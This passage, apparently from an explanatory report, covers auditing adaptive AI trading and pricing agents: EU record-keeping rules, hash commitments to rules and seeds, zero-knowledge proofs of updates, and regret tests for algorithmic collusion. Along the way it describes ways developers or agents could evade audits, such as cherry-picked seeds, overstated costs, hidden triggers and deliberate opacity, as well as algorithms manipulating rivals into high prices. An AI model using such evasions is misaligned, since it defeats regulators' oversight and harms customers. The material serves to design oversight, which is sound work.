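A regulator could use these records to reconstruct what an agent did, but not necessarily why. None of the standard's 29 articles mentions random seeds or what an algorithm has learned. The record of changes is also designed for changes that a person makes and approves, but a learner may adjust its own settings thousands of times a day. MiFID II does require enough records for the regulator to monitor compliance, and a regulator might interpret this to include seeds and learned states. But if it asks for them only after an incident, the firm may no longer have them.

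RTS 6 also limits the damage an algorithm can do. Firms must block orders that exceed set prices or sizes, and must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These limits apply even to an algorithm that nobody can read, but they don't protect it from a shaper that stays within them.

### Do these duties cover learning after deployment?

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, addressed this question in its February 2026 *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Retraining a machine learning component is one example. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

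This covers periodic retraining, but it is less clear whether it covers in-context adaptation, where a language model changes its behaviour because of its notes on past trades, without being retrained. ESMA's broad definition might still apply, but "modification" could also mean only changes the firm itself makes. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding.

Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary, explains that firms should consider whether their trading signals come from deterministic or non-deterministic technology when they set limits on orders. They should also consider the risks of more advanced methods such as reinforcement learning. This guidance covers the limits around the algorithm, not the records an investigator would need to reproduce its choices.

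The EU's AI Act has separate documentation duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must describe the system's general logic and algorithms, and any planned changes. Authorities must protect the source code and trade secrets they receive. If a system keeps learning after release, it doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented for the first one.

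These provisions suit an adaptive agent fairly well, but they would not apply to most of the agents discussed here. ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed annually. The list does not cover bargaining or retail pricing in general either. MiFID II applies only to financial instruments, so an agent that negotiates hotel rates falls outside both sets of duties.

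Evaluations before release cannot fill this gap alone, because an evaluator may be able to examine the agent's starting state and learning rule, but not what it will learn from counterparts it has yet to meet.

### Committing to a rule and a seed

A developer can let an auditor check an agent later without showing anyone the rule beforehand. It does this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and there is no known practical way to recover the file from a hash made with a modern function such as SHA-256. The procedure works like this:

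1. The developer puts the rule's code, settings and starting state in a file and draws a secret 256-bit seed.
2. It computes a single hash of the file and the seed together and publishes the result.
3. The agent plays, generating all its random draws from the seed. The developer logs everything the agent receives and every move it makes.
4. Later, the developer gives the auditor the file, the seed and the log.
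5. The auditor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. The auditor then reruns the agent on the logged inputs and checks that it makes the same moves.

A developer that secretly ran a different program would almost certainly fail the last step, even if that program used the same probabilities. If the agent made 100 choices by coin toss, the chance that all of them would match would be about 1 in 10³⁰.

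The hash should include the seed because a counterpart could otherwise test guesses about the rule. If the developer hashed only a standard program with one of the 1,024 combinations of step size and sensitivity used earlier, anyone who had the program could hash all 1,024 versions and find the match. Including an unknown 256-bit seed makes this search infeasible.

The procedure still lets a developer choose a convenient seed. Suppose the agent is meant to defect in a random 10% of rounds, and the developer wants it to defect in three particular rounds. About one seed in 1,000 will do this, and a computer can find one almost instantly. To prevent this, the auditor can announce a random number after the developer has published the hash, and the agent can combine that number with the secret seed to generate its draws. The developer can then no longer choose the outcome, and counterparts can't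 predict the draws because they don't know the seed.

The auditor must also know that the log is genuine, since a false record of what counterparts did could make a bad move look justified. Counterparts could keep their own copies or digitally sign their messages. If the agent learns from thousands of customers, though, the auditor may need all their records to rerun the agent, which creates a privacy problem.

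Showing an auditor the seed would also reveal the agent's future draws if the agent kept using it. The developer should therefore start each audit period with a new seed. The developer can't replace the rule as easily, so the auditor still has to keep the rule confidential.

### Proving that an update followed the rule

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to keep the rule hidden even from the auditor. The proof shows that a computation followed a stated procedure without revealing the private data in it. The developer first commits to the model's weights and training data, then attaches a proof to each update. Xia and colleagues explain that checking a proof typically takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes far longer than the original computation.

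Training is especially hard to prove because it runs for a long time, keeps changing the model's state and often involves randomness, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Recent systems make the task easier by proving only fine-tuning, in which a small set of added weights changes and the rest of the model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that a laptop could check the proof of one such update in 7.6 milliseconds, and a combined proof covering 10,000 updates in 132 milliseconds.

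Other systems instead prove properties of the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer proves how well a committed model scores on texts that the auditor chooses. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes proofs that a private network meets a stated guarantee. The table gives the reported times for both kinds of proof, which are only roughly comparable because the systems used different hardware and settings.

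| What the developer proves | Size of model | Time to produce the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning update followed the stated procedure | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| The same, in a different system | Not reported | 17–31 seconds | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
| An update limited each training example's influence and added the stated noise | Up to 11.2 million weights | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example | Xia and colleagues |
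| The committed model gets a certain score on a 512-token text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| The same | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| A private network meets a stated guarantee | A very small image classifier | 45 seconds | *Certified but Private* |

Proving 1,000 fine-tuning updates would take 34 to 69 hours on one graphics processor, at 122 to 249 seconds per update. The updates themselves would take two to four minutes, about a thousandth as long. A company that retrains its agent once a month could perhaps accept this delay, but it would probably be too long for an agent that updates after every conversation. An auditor who is allowed to see the rule can rerun the updates, so these proofs are most useful when the developer will not show the rule to anyone.

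The proof that an agent adds the noise its developer claims could support the defences based on differential privacy. Without it, a counterpart or overseer would have to take the developer's word.

The method of Liang and colleagues may suit agents that adapt in context. The auditor chooses what to measure, the developer commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to those texts. Liang and colleagues suggest measuring the model's prediction error or a safety score, for example, but an auditor could also use records of past games as the texts and measure how likely the model is to defect after each one. The developer would have to commit to the agent's hidden prompt as well. The reported times are somewhat optimistic for this purpose because they cover the model's main operations, not a complete proof.

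A valid proof shows that the agent followed its rule, but the rule itself could still be harmful, for example if it contains a hidden trigger. Liang and colleagues' method shows how the finished model behaves on the chosen texts, but not how the developer trained it.

### Testing a pricing algorithm by its regret

A developer could publish a guarantee about its agent and keep the learning rule's details private, for example by announcing that the agent has no swap regret. This limits a shaper to its Stackelberg value, whatever the agent's step size or seed. An overseer would need access to the algorithm to check that the guarantee holds against every possible opponent, but can measure the agent's regret in past games without it.

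Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed a test of this kind for sellers that set prices by algorithm. The regulator applies a statistical test to the data the algorithm collects to measure its calibrated regret, also called swap regret. A seller with low calibrated regret is responding to the market almost as profitably as it can, as competing sellers do. A seller that helps keep prices high usually gives up profit it could have made by charging less than its rivals.

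For example, suppose an algorithm charges $3 in 90% of rounds and $2 in the rest, and the item costs nothing to supply. Over 1,000 rounds, it sells 270 units in the 900 rounds at $3 and 60 units in the 100 rounds at $2. It earns an average of $0.90 a round at the higher price and $1.20 at the lower one. If it had charged $2 in those 900 rounds too, it would have earned about $270 more. Its calibrated regret is $0.27 a round, which suggests that it isn't competing.

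In this test, randomization helps the auditor, because the occasional $2 prices show what a price cut would have earned. But the auditor also needs to know the probability of each price in each round. Without those probabilities, if the algorithm tended to cut prices when few people were buying, a simple average would make low prices look less profitable than they were.

The original test required the algorithm to have some chance of charging every possible price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. For a price that the algorithm never charges, the auditor assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret highest while still being consistent with the data. A seller can pass only if its regret is low even under that assumption.

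They also show why a test of ordinary regret would be too weak. In their example, one seller manipulates a mean-based rival into keeping prices high for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in a competitive market, yet neither has any ordinary regret in the long run. The regulator also has to test every seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that prices become competitive when both sellers have no swap regret but can stay near the monopoly level when only one does.

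A seller can still pass the audit by overstating its costs. In the example above, $3 becomes the more profitable price if the item costs more than $1 to supply, so a seller that persuaded the auditor that its cost was $1.50 would pass. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, sellers using Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reached high prices. They failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow estimate of their costs, but passed when the auditor allowed for costs far above the true figure. Hidden payoffs therefore hinder overseers as well as shapers, so a regulator needs independent evidence of a seller's costs.

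The test covers only one run of the algorithm, so it cannot detect a hidden trigger that nobody set off during that run. Hartline and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Chassang and Ortner that applies to the algorithm itself. The seller attaches a monitoring program, or "pricing wrapper", to its algorithm to ensure that the two together have no regret. A regulator could publish and check the wrapper while the seller kept the rest of the algorithm secret. However, a guarantee of no ordinary regret would still allow the manipulation described above.

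### Can a counterpart use the same evidence?

If an auditor can infer a learning rule from public play, a counterpart with the same records and enough computing power can too. An auditor therefore needs either private information or a question it can answer without inferring the rule. Regret audits offer both, because the seller can give the auditor its price probabilities and costs in confidence, and the auditor only needs to find out whether the seller's prices were profitable.

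This advantage shrinks if the auditor has to work from prices alone. Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate the price probabilities by grouping prices from consecutive rounds, as long as the algorithm learns slowly. Suppose the auditor groups 100 prices at a time. If the probability of a price changes by 0.0001 a round, it moves by only 0.01 while the auditor collects them. If it changes by 0.01 a round, it could go from 0 to 1, and the estimate would be unreliable. A competitor that sees the same prices can make the same estimate, so an algorithm that is easy to audit this way is also easy for the competitor to track.

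### The risks of confidential access

Anyone who sees a confidential rule may leak it. If 50 people have access and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With five people, it is about 5%. EU trading regulations can give quite a few people access. RTS 6 requires firms to give outside compliance contractors the same access to information as their own compliance staff. Under MiFID II, a firm's regulator must also pass on what it receives if a trading venue's regulator requests it. RTS 6 requires firms to restrict critical access to their systems and test their security every year, but these measures protect only the firm's copy.

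Confidential access also excludes people who might find problems that a regulator misses. A customer who suspects that an agent manipulated them cannot check, and independent researchers cannot study the rule. Zero-knowledge proofs help a little, since anyone can verify them, but outsiders can check only the statements that the developer agrees to prove. A developer could also publish each rule and its seeds some time after retiring it. This would let outsiders investigate old incidents, although it would help shapers if the next version worked similarly.

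### Should agents be hard to read?

The main argument for secrecy is that publishing a rule can harm the people the agent serves. A shaper with the code can practise on exact copies of the agent, and one that knows a buyer's highest acceptable price can demand it. Openness between competitors can also hurt customers. Agents that can read each other's rules may find it easier to cooperate, and competing sellers could use this to keep prices high together. Hartline and colleagues mention a US Department of Justice lawsuit alleging that landlords used RealPage's pricing software to share sensitive information and align their rents. Disclosing rival sellers' rules only to a regulator may therefore be better than publishing them.

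Advocates of openness can reply that secrecy often gives little protection, because a shaper can learn to exploit the agent from its play or by practising on similar learners. Secrecy then mostly keeps the rule from people with fewer resources, such as researchers and customers. It also makes oversight depend on a few officials having the time and skill to read what developers file. If they lack either, a government may turn to blunter measures. San Francisco, for example, banned algorithmic rent-setting altogether, and Hartline and colleagues criticise the ban for also excluding algorithms that promote competition.

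Much of this conflict concerns the learning rule itself. A developer can publish the rule and still keep its seeds, its customers' limits and the agent's current internal state private. Publishing does the least harm when the protection the rule gives doesn't depend on secrecy, as with a no-swap-regret algorithm. The case for secrecy is strongest when an agent has no such guarantee and its rule is unusual enough that shapers would struggle to imitate it.

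Secrecy could also set a harmful precedent. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 agents are deceptive and all 10 are deliberately hard to read. If only 2% of the honest agents are hard to read, about a third of the hard-to-read agents are deceptive, so an overseer has good reason to investigate each one. If half of the honest agents make themselves hard to read as a defence against shaping, only about 2% of the hard-to-read agents are deceptive, and the overseer would have to investigate about 500 agents to find the same 10.
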